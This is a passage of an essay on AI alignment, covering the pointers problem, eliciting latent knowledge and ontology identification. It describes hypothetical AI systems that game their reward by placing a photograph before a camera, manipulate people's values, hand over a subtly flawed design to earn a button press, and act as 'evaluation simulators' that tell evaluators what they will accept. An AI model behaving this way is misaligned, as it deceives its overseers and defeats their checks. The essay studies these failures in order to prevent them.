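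This seems to describe what we want, because the gardener decides what the AI should track without limiting it to what she already knows. But her trust is another judgement that the AI could influence, and Demski treats manipulation as a separate problem.

The easy version of that problem is a system that takes control of its own reward. Developers can prevent this by having the system score its plans in advance with its present goal, so that a plan to change the goal gains nothing. In the garden, this would stop the system from rewriting the program that checks the pictures, but not from putting up a photograph, because that plan already gets the highest score under a goal about pictures.

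In the hard version, the system manipulates people so that their values become easier to satisfy, perhaps by persuading the owner to prefer dried roses. Armstrong proposed removing the routes for manipulation from the system's model before it decides. Demski objects that this could lead to absurd plans. If Sally and Ben are in the same room and equally easy to persuade, a system that treats only Sally as immune will plan as if they would react differently to the same words.

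### Knowing what someone means and acting on it

A critic of Wentworth's post asked why plain English isn't a good enough pointer, since a very capable AI would surely understand what people mean by "rose" or "happiness". The agreement between text models' concepts gives this argument some support.

Wentworth replied that understanding isn't enough. Suppose developers train an AI to maximise how often a person presses a button, and the person promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion power plant. The AI may understand perfectly what the person wants and still hand over a design with a flaw that the person won't notice until after pressing the button.

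The critic thought this was a different problem, one of motivation. If we talked with an alien until we shared a concept of human happiness, it would know what "happiness" referred to but might still not care about it. Wentworth answered that whether we direct an alien by orders, labelled examples or brain surgery, we have to specify exactly the thing we want, and that this is the pointers problem.

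The critic's distinction is useful because a system's word and its goal can refer to different things. The system in the garden might have an excellent concept of the rose and use it to choose a convincing photograph of it. Finding that concept inside the system therefore doesn't show that its goal is about the rose, and developers would still need feedback that selects such a goal. Wentworth is right that selecting it also requires a precise pointer.

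In a comment on the follow-up post, Demski explains why such feedback is hard to build. Feedback that depends only on a system's outputs can't distinguish a system that has learned the intended concept from one that has learned to model the feedback process. The second system scores at least as well, so training doesn't select against it.

### The weather reporter

In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem about eliciting latent knowledge. Their example is an AI that answers questions about the weather. It receives a report with measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, along with a question about one variable, and answers with a value for that variable.

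The AI observes the measurements, but sunshine is latent because nobody measured it. The AI can still make a reasonable guess about the sunshine because sunshine affects the measurements.

The developers have observables and latent variables of their own, and these limit what they can reward. They can compare the answer "12 degrees" with the report, but they have nothing to compare "sunny" with. In ELK, "latent" therefore means latent for whoever asks the question. The AI may observe something that the developers don't, or it may understand the same data better. For example, a drone might send its operator the raw laser measurements it uses to detect obstacles, but only the drone can work out the shapes of the obstacles from them.

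An answer is *truthful* if it gives the variable's real value. It is *honest* if it gives the value that the AI's own world-model makes most probable. In symbols, the answer y to a question about Y is honest when

P(Y = y | observations) ≥ P(Y = ŷ | observations) for every possible value ŷ

with the probabilities taken from the AI's world-model. If the AI gives sunshine a probability of 0.6, rain 0.2 and fog 0.2, then "sunny" is the honest answer, even if the day turns out to be foggy. Similarly, a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will sometimes make an honest call that is false.

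The AI's "beliefs" here are just the probabilities in its world-model. Friedl and colleagues try not to take a position on whether AI systems have minds.

### When developers can reward honesty

If the developers can check every answer against the truth, they can give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With the probabilities above, "sunny" has an average reward of 0.6, and the other answers have 0.2 each. The honest answer has the highest average reward, even though the developers never look at the AI's beliefs and the AI is sometimes wrong.

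Random errors in checking need not spoil this. Suppose the only choices are "sunny" and "not sunny", the chance of sun is 0.6, and the checker gets one day in ten wrong at random. "Sunny" then earns 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58 on average, while "not sunny" earns 0.42.

Friedl and colleagues also prove that honest and truthful answers coincide for an AI that has enough information and ability. It has enough information if its observations leave only one possible answer, and enough ability if it continues to perform almost as well as possible when conditions change. For example, if the wind gauge jams and always reads zero, a capable AI stops relying on it. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved earlier that an AI with this ability must have a nearly accurate model of what causes what. The result holds for almost all environments in which the best policy depends on the circumstances and the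 AI's answer affects nothing except its reward. An AI that reports the weather can meet the last condition, but one that waters a rose can't, because watering affects the rose.

Predictable errors are much worse. Suppose the checker calls every dry day sunny. One morning the report shows cold, still, dry air, and the AI assigns fog the highest probability. "Fog" will earn 0 and "sunny" 1. Friedl and colleagues prove, under the same conditions on the environment, that if the evaluator makes errors of this kind during training, every AI that performs as well as possible is dishonest. Such an AI is an *evaluation simulator*, which gives whatever answer it predicts the evaluator will accept. The camera in the garden also makes a predictable error when a photograph is in front of it, which is why a system with a printer can learn to put one there.

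Economists have other ways to give people an incentive to be honest. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best to bid what the object is worth to them. But this works only because the auctioneer hands over the object to the winner. ELK requires an AI that people can question after training, when no reward depends on its answers.

### Perfect feedback and the evaluation simulator

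The main theorem shows that error-free feedback in training isn't enough to guarantee an honest AI. Suppose the evaluator is always right in training but makes mistakes in some situation that training didn't include. If, for all the developers know, the training method might produce any AI that performs perfectly in training, it might produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest AI.

The proof compares two ways of scoring an answer:

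- U gives 1 point if the answer is the most probable true value, given what the AI observes.
- Ũ gives 1 point if the answer matches the evaluator's verdict.

As long as the evaluator is right, the same answers are best under both. An AI that maximises Ũ in every situation performs perfectly in training, so nothing it does there distinguishes it from an honest AI. Outside training, when the evaluator is wrong, it repeats the evaluator's error, while an honest AI would not. So feedback that depends only on behaviour can't guarantee honesty.

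Checking computer code is a more practical example. An engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and all the labels in the training set are right. One AI might learn to predict whether the code works, and another might learn to predict the engineer's label. They disagree only about code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find, which is where the engineer most needs help.

The theorem shows that an evaluation simulator is possible, but not how likely it is. The proof relies heavily on the assumption that training might produce any AI that performs perfectly, since it then only has to describe one dishonest AI that does. Real training methods favour some solutions over others. An AI that reports its best guess might be simpler than one that also models the evaluator, in which case a preference for simplicity would help. The same preference would do harm if the evaluator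 were easier to predict than the weather. The theorem's conclusion would not apply if developers knew that their method favoured honest solutions.

Better checks don't eliminate the problem. If the developers install an instrument that records sunshine, they can train the AI on cases they previously got wrong. This training rules out an AI that predicts their old verdicts, but not one that predicts the verdicts they give with the instrument. The theorem applies again as long as the improved evaluator is wrong in some situation outside training.

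Friedl and colleagues prove a more general version for any two goals that reward the same behaviour in training but very different behaviour elsewhere. This version doesn't require the system to answer questions, so it also covers the system that never had a photograph during training.

### A problem that remains when the words are clear

The theorem assumes that the developers' and the AI's world-models contain the same variables, and that each variable has its own name, which both use. So when the developers ask about sunshine, the question can only refer to sunshine, and the AI doesn't confuse it with the evaluator's opinion of it. The earlier puzzles about rabbit parts, duplicate gardens and shifted interpretations can't arise.

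The AI may still give the evaluator's opinion, even though the word "sunshine" refers to the right thing. This supports the critic who separated understanding from motivation. It also means that a guaranteed translation between the AI's concepts and ours, of the kind Wentworth and Lorell studied, would not by itself make the AI honest.

Real systems may not share our variables, which makes the problem harder. Friedl and colleagues ask what it would mean for a system to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in its world-model. They leave this question, which is close to Wentworth's question about ghosts, to future work.

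### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies to training that depends only on what an AI does. Friedl and colleagues suggest that developers might avoid it by using feedback from interpretability methods, which analyse a model's internal states. An honest AI and an evaluation simulator must compute their answers differently, even if they give the same answers throughout training. But the AI may not have beliefs that these methods can read. The methods could also make mistakes, and if developers train the AI on the readings, it might learn to produce good readings without becoming honest.

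*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center, which also published the original ELK report, describes a related approach. It aims to distinguish a prediction that the diamond will stay in the vault from a prediction that someone will tamper with the cameras so that it only appears to stay. As the title suggests, the approach looks for anomalies in the mechanism behind a prediction. In the garden, the picture normally shows a rose because light from the rose reaches the lens. A photograph produces the same picture in a different way, and a program might detect the difference without a complete definition of a rose. But a new pane of glass in front of the camera would also change how the picture is produced, so someone has to decide which changes matter.

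Demski also suggests giving feedback on how a system reasons, for example by telling it that a plan to manipulate people rests on a wrong interpretation of its goal. The system would have to treat all feedback as evidence of what people want rather than as the final standard. Demski credits a similar approach to an earlier document by Eliezer Yudkowsky, but doesn't think the document contains enough to make the idea work.

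Developers can also turn some latent variables into observables, as Galle did with a telescope. This is worth doing when the instrument is cheap and the question is important, but Friedl and colleagues expect that some facts of interest will always be out of reach. They offer no solution of their own. They call for experiments, including tests on models that researchers have deliberately given hidden knowledge, and for studies of whether honesty on questions that people can check carries over to questions that they can't. Such studies could begin to show how often training produces an evaluation simulator in practice.

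## Keeping a goal's referent when the world-model changes

Friedl and colleagues assumed that an AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables. But an AI that keeps learning may replace its variables with better ones, and a goal written in the old variables may then refer to nothing in the new model. Working out what the goal should now refer to is the *ontology identification problem*, where "ontology" means the set of things a world-model contains. It is like the pointers problem, except that the two models belong to the same agent at different times.

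### An agent that makes diamond

The standard example comes from *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment. An agent's goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond seems much easier to define than happiness or even a flower, because its amount is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agent also has unlimited computing power, so the only difficulty is specifying the goal.

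Programmers who write this definition into the agent can still go wrong, either because they don't know what carbon atoms ultimately consist of or because they know this but can't find carbon atoms in the agent's model. According to Arbital, the second problem is likely to arise first in practice, because an agent will probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers new physics.

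Arbital's first attempt uses AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers all the computer programs that could predict what it will sense after each action, and chooses the actions with the highest predicted reward. To make it maximise diamond instead, we would need a rule for finding how much diamond any such program represents. We know what a program's output means, because it has to match the signal from the agent's camera, but we have no general way to interpret its internal workings. A program might, for example, predict well by simulating a civilisation whose members make the predictions. Rewarding AIXI for pictures of diamonds wouldn't solve the problem, since it could put a photograph in front of the camera.

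The second attempt allows only programs that we can read. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. They restrict the agent to simulated universes of indivisible atoms, in which each carbon atom has the label 6 and a list of the atoms bonded to it. Diamond is easy to count in these universes, but none of them is like ours. When the agent sees the results of nuclear experiments, the simplest explanation it can find is an enormous computer, built from indivisible atoms, that simulates nuclear physics and controls what the camera shows. The agent will then try to make diamond in the universe outside this computer, and it isn't clear what that would lead it to do in our universe.

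Letting the agent consider more kinds of universe doesn't help if the definition of diamond stays the same. An agent that accepted nuclear physics would find no atoms labeled 6 in that theory, so it would expect none of its actions to make diamond if the theory were true. Its choices would depend entirely on the small remaining chance that it lives in a universe of indivisible atoms. We could write today's physics into the definition, but this would work only if nobody ever discovers anything more basic than quantum fields.

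### Finding diamond again after each change

Arbital's other proposals involve looking for diamond again whenever the model changes. They need a model that people can interpret, such as a network of causes and effects. Such networks can represent almost any environment, but the one that predicts best might do so by simulating another program that nobody can read.

If the model is readable, a program could search it for a structure that resembles diamond. It might look for objects that each contain six parts of each of three kinds and are bound to four others of the same type. The search doesn't depend on the model's label for carbon, but the programmers have to guess how a model they have never seen will represent carbon.

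We could also define diamond as whatever causes pictures of diamonds. This definition has the same problem as causal theories of reference, because the light, the stone and the pressure that formed the stone all helped cause the picture.

A more promising idea is to give the agent a model with several levels. The goal could refer to a high-level concept, such as a certain hard, clear material, and the agent could revise its account of what the material is made of without changing the goal. People kept the word "diamond" through several revisions of physics in roughly this way. According to Arbital, no formal theory of such models was known. Eisenstat's condensation organises information at several levels, but it doesn't explain how a goal should carry over when the levels themselves change.

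Finally, the agent could ask its programmers whenever it is unsure. But "programmer" is also a concept in the old model. If the agent defines programmers as made of indivisible atoms, it won't find anyone to ask.

A commenter on the Arbital article thought the diamond example was misleading, because people are tempted to define such a simple goal by hand, which nobody expects to work for real human values. If an agent had learned from experience what "programmer" refers to, it could use the same method after its model of physics changed. More likely, its beliefs about programmers would change along with its other beliefs. This is a good reply to the worry about finding someone to ask. But even a learned concept may have more than one reasonable translation into the new model, as carbon does.

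### Which atoms count as carbon

Once the agent knows about nuclei, the obvious translation of "carbon atom" is "atom with six protons", but "atom with six protons and six neutrons" is also possible, because most carbon atoms have six neutrons. CIAAW's *Carbon*, a page from the international commission on atomic weights, lists carbon-12, which has six neutrons, as 98.84% to 99.04% of natural carbon. The two translations therefore agree on about 99% of natural carbon but disagree on carbon-13, which has seven neutrons and makes up nearly all the rest. Arbital makes the same point with the much rarer carbon-14, which has eight neutrons.

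The old model gives no basis for choosing between them, because it had a single label for all carbon and the two isotopes form the same kinds of bonds. The presence of some carbon-13 in the samples the agent called "carbon" doesn't show that the word must cover it, since a natural diamond usually contains some nitrogen as well, and we call that an impurity. Someone has to decide which differences matter, as with Putnam's "water".

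The disagreement matters more for diamond than for carbon, because an atom counts as diamond only if it and its four neighbours are all carbon. If the isotopes are mixed at random, the chance that all five atoms are carbon-12 is about 0.99⁵, or 95%, so a natural diamond contains about 5% less diamond under the narrower translation than under the broader one. An agent using the narrower translation would have a reason to separate the isotopes before making diamond.

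The better translation depends on why someone wanted diamond. A jeweller would have no reason to exclude carbon-13. Carbon-14 slowly decays into nitrogen, so someone who wanted the diamond to last might exclude it. Arbital compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. We may know exactly which mental abilities chimpanzees have and still not know how much to care about them. If we redefine "person" in terms of such abilities, we partly answer that moral question, perhaps without noticing.

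### Matching the old model to the new one

The most concrete procedure for translating a goal comes from de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. It applies to an agent whose old and new models each have a finite number of hidden states. In each model, a table T gives the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a table A gives the probability of each thing the agent might sense in each state. The procedure looks for a mapping φ from new states to old ones. φ may split a new state between several old ones, so the value of a new state s is an average of the old values:

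U_new(s) = the sum over all old states t of φ(t | s) × U_old(t)

To find φ, de Blanc also uses a second mapping, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, though it need not be an exact inverse. The two mappings should satisfy, as nearly as possible,

φ⁻¹ T₀ φ ≈ T₁ for each action, and A₀ φ ≈ A₁

where 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. The first condition says that we should be able to translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there, and translate the prediction back. The second says that both models should predict the same sensations. The same conditions apply in the opposite direction, and de Blanc measures the total error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

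De Blanc's example is an agent that believes its corridor has four places and then learns that it has five. The agent can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. To map between the old places and the new ones, de Blanc ran a search that starts from random numbers and keeps changing them as long as the match improves. The search found several mappings that no small change could improve. The best of ten runs matched the ends with the ends and split the new middle place almost equally between the second and third old places.

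De Blanc's agent wants to stand at the right end. The table also shows what the same mapping would do with two other goals.

| New place | Old place | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is the right half | Value if each step right adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

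The original goal translates well, because the agent can see the right end in both models. For the goal of standing in the right half, the middle place is worth half a point, even if the agent knows it is there. The agent doesn't know whether the middle counts as part of the right half, and it can't find out by exploring the corridor. If the old goal gives one point for each step, then after translation the steps into and out of the middle are worth only half as much as the others. An agent could prefer to space the values evenly, but the old goal doesn't determine whether it should.

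Translating the middle place into the old model and back returns the middle only 28% of the time. De Blanc says both round trips between the models come close to leaving every state unchanged, but this is true only of the ends.

In a smaller model, two mappings can be equally good. Suppose a rose is in one of two closed sheds, labeled north and south in the old model. The agent can wait or press a button that moves the rose to the other shed, and it can't sense where the rose is. The new model is identical except that the sheds are labeled 1 and 2. We can match shed 1 with north and shed 2 with south, or the reverse. Either way, waiting leaves the rose where it is and the button moves it, so neither mapping has any error. If the goal is to have the rose in the north shed, the first mapping makes shed 1 the target and the second makes shed 2 the target.

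De Blanc wants the mapping to ignore labels and to be exact when two models have the same structure, and both mappings for the sheds meet these requirements. The example is a small version of Putnam's permutation argument. A window into one of the sheds would break the tie, because what the agent sensed would then depend on where the rose was.

For carbon, de Blanc's procedure would probably produce the broader translation if the agent could run only chemical tests, because carbon-13 would behave much like the old model's carbon. If the agent could also weigh single atoms, carbon-13 would match less well. The translation would thus depend on the agent's instruments, not on why anyone wanted diamond. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also assumes that the agent's senses and possible actions stay the same.

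In practice, the agent may not have to search for a mapping, because the evidence for a new theory often shows how it relates to the old one. Someone who discovers the nucleus by experimenting on carbon knows which material they experimented on. This would keep the agent from confusing carbon with nitrogen, but it wouldn't settle whether to count carbon-13 as carbon.

### Extending a concept beyond its examples

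Developers could instead train a program to apply a concept, using examples that people have labelled. In research on eliciting latent knowledge, a *reporter* is a program that reads a model's internal states and answers a question such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People can label only the easy cases. Automated ontology identification would be a method for finding a reporter that never answers "yes" when the right answer is "no", and that answers "yes" in at least one case beyond the easy ones. The reporter may answer "no" in uncertain cases.

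One argument is that these modest-looking requirements lead to something implausible. The reporter's "yes" is always right, so we can add the new case to the easy ones, train another model and look for another reporter. If we can always repeat this until no cases are left, the reporters together will answer every case correctly.

Some of those cases will be so unfamiliar that people would have to revise their own concepts, and how they did so would depend on what they valued. Suppose a surgical robot could turn a dog into its mirror image, down to the last molecule. Its organs would all look healthy, but the dog would starve because its body couldn't use ordinary food. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original, and moving or turning either the dog or the diamond would do no harm. A safe method would have to treat mirroring as harmful to the dog but not to the diamond. It is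 hard to see how it could learn this from people who had never heard of mirror-image molecules. The conclusion is that a safe method would need information about human values that its examples don't contain.

This does not prove impossibility. It assumes that developers can keep finding suitable models, and nobody has shown that the repeated extensions would eventually cover every case.

One reply is that the reporter can decline to judge ambiguous cases. If someone takes a diamond apart and rebuilds it, the reporter needn't decide whether it is still the same diamond. A system trying to keep the diamond safe can choose a plan under which it clearly remains the same diamond. The same approach would work for carbon. An agent that isn't sure whether carbon-13 counts as carbon can make its diamonds entirely from carbon-12, which counts under both translations, and lose only about 1% of its material.

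But the agent can do this only because it knows there are two translations. The mirrored dog doesn't look ambiguous, so the reporter would first have to recognise that something was wrong. Defenders of the argument say that knowing when to stop also requires knowing what people value.

A stronger reply is that the argument shifts to cases the method wasn't meant to cover. The method was supposed to answer only questions with definite answers, such as whether an ordinary diamond is in an ordinary vault. It may be reasonable to expect suitable models for all of those cases, but not for every strange case. If we keep to the definite cases, the extensions stop when those run out. I think this reply succeeds against the claim that safe extension is impossible, but we still need a way to tell where the definite cases end, and a list of easy examples doesn't provide one.

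### The flower in a quantum simulation

In a comment under *Pointing to a Flower*, Wentworth claims that his boundary proposal "holds just fine" if the simulator switches from classical to quantum physics. The post doesn't work this out, but there is good reason to expect it. The definition of diamond names a particular kind of atom, whereas Wentworth's boundary depends only on how much information the variables inside it carry about those far away. The flower's cells should keep their layout just as long in a quantum simulation, so a boundary that loses the flower should still need a far larger summary than one that follows it.

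This works only if both simulators use the same space, or there is a rule for converting one space into the other, because the user drew the boundary at time zero as a region of space. Someone also has to identify which of the new simulator's variables count as far away. If the switch changed that choice, it could change the answer in cases with several acceptable boundaries, such as the ship rebuilt from its old planks.

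The noise between the flower and distant objects must still wipe out the details of the cells. This seems likely, and quantum noise would supply some of the uncertainty that a deterministic garden lacks. The penalty for complicated boundaries is less certain to carry over, because a boundary with a short description in terms of particle positions may need a longer one in quantum terms.

The list of particles, one of the required outputs, would also have to change, because quantum particles don't generally have exact positions and two electrons have no separate identities to list. The code could still return a bounding box and a picture, but it would have to replace the list with something like the density of each kind of matter in each place.

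Wentworth contrasts the proposal with an image-recognition network, which he expects to fail after the switch. A network that took particle positions as input would fail, but one that took rendered pictures might still work if the new simulator produced similar pictures.

Even if Wentworth is right, the boundary follows one object and doesn't define a kind. It could follow a particular diamond when the agent's model of physics changes, without settling whether a new stone made of carbon-13 is diamond. To keep the rose by the gate alive, the agent has to find the same rose in its new model and also decide what "alive" now means.

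### Moving concepts between trained models

Researchers could test Wentworth's claim on a small scale by simulating the same wave twice, once as moving particles and once as a density at each point on a grid, and checking whether the method finds the same boundary in both simulations.

The closest tests with trained models come from Jha and colleagues (2025), who translated between text models, and Murphy and Brostow (2026), who transferred "elephant" from a text model to one that answers questions about pictures. Both suggest that ordinary concepts can survive a change of model. But "elephant" has an obvious counterpart in the second model, so its transfer doesn't show what happens when a concept has two possible counterparts, as carbon does.

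To test this, researchers could train one model on pictures in which every rose is red and no other flower is, and a second on pictures that also include white roses and red tulips. They could then transfer the first model's concept of a rose to the second and check whether it picks out roses or red flowers. If the result varies with the method of transfer, or between repeated runs of the same training, the first model's concept probably didn't determine which of the two it referred to.
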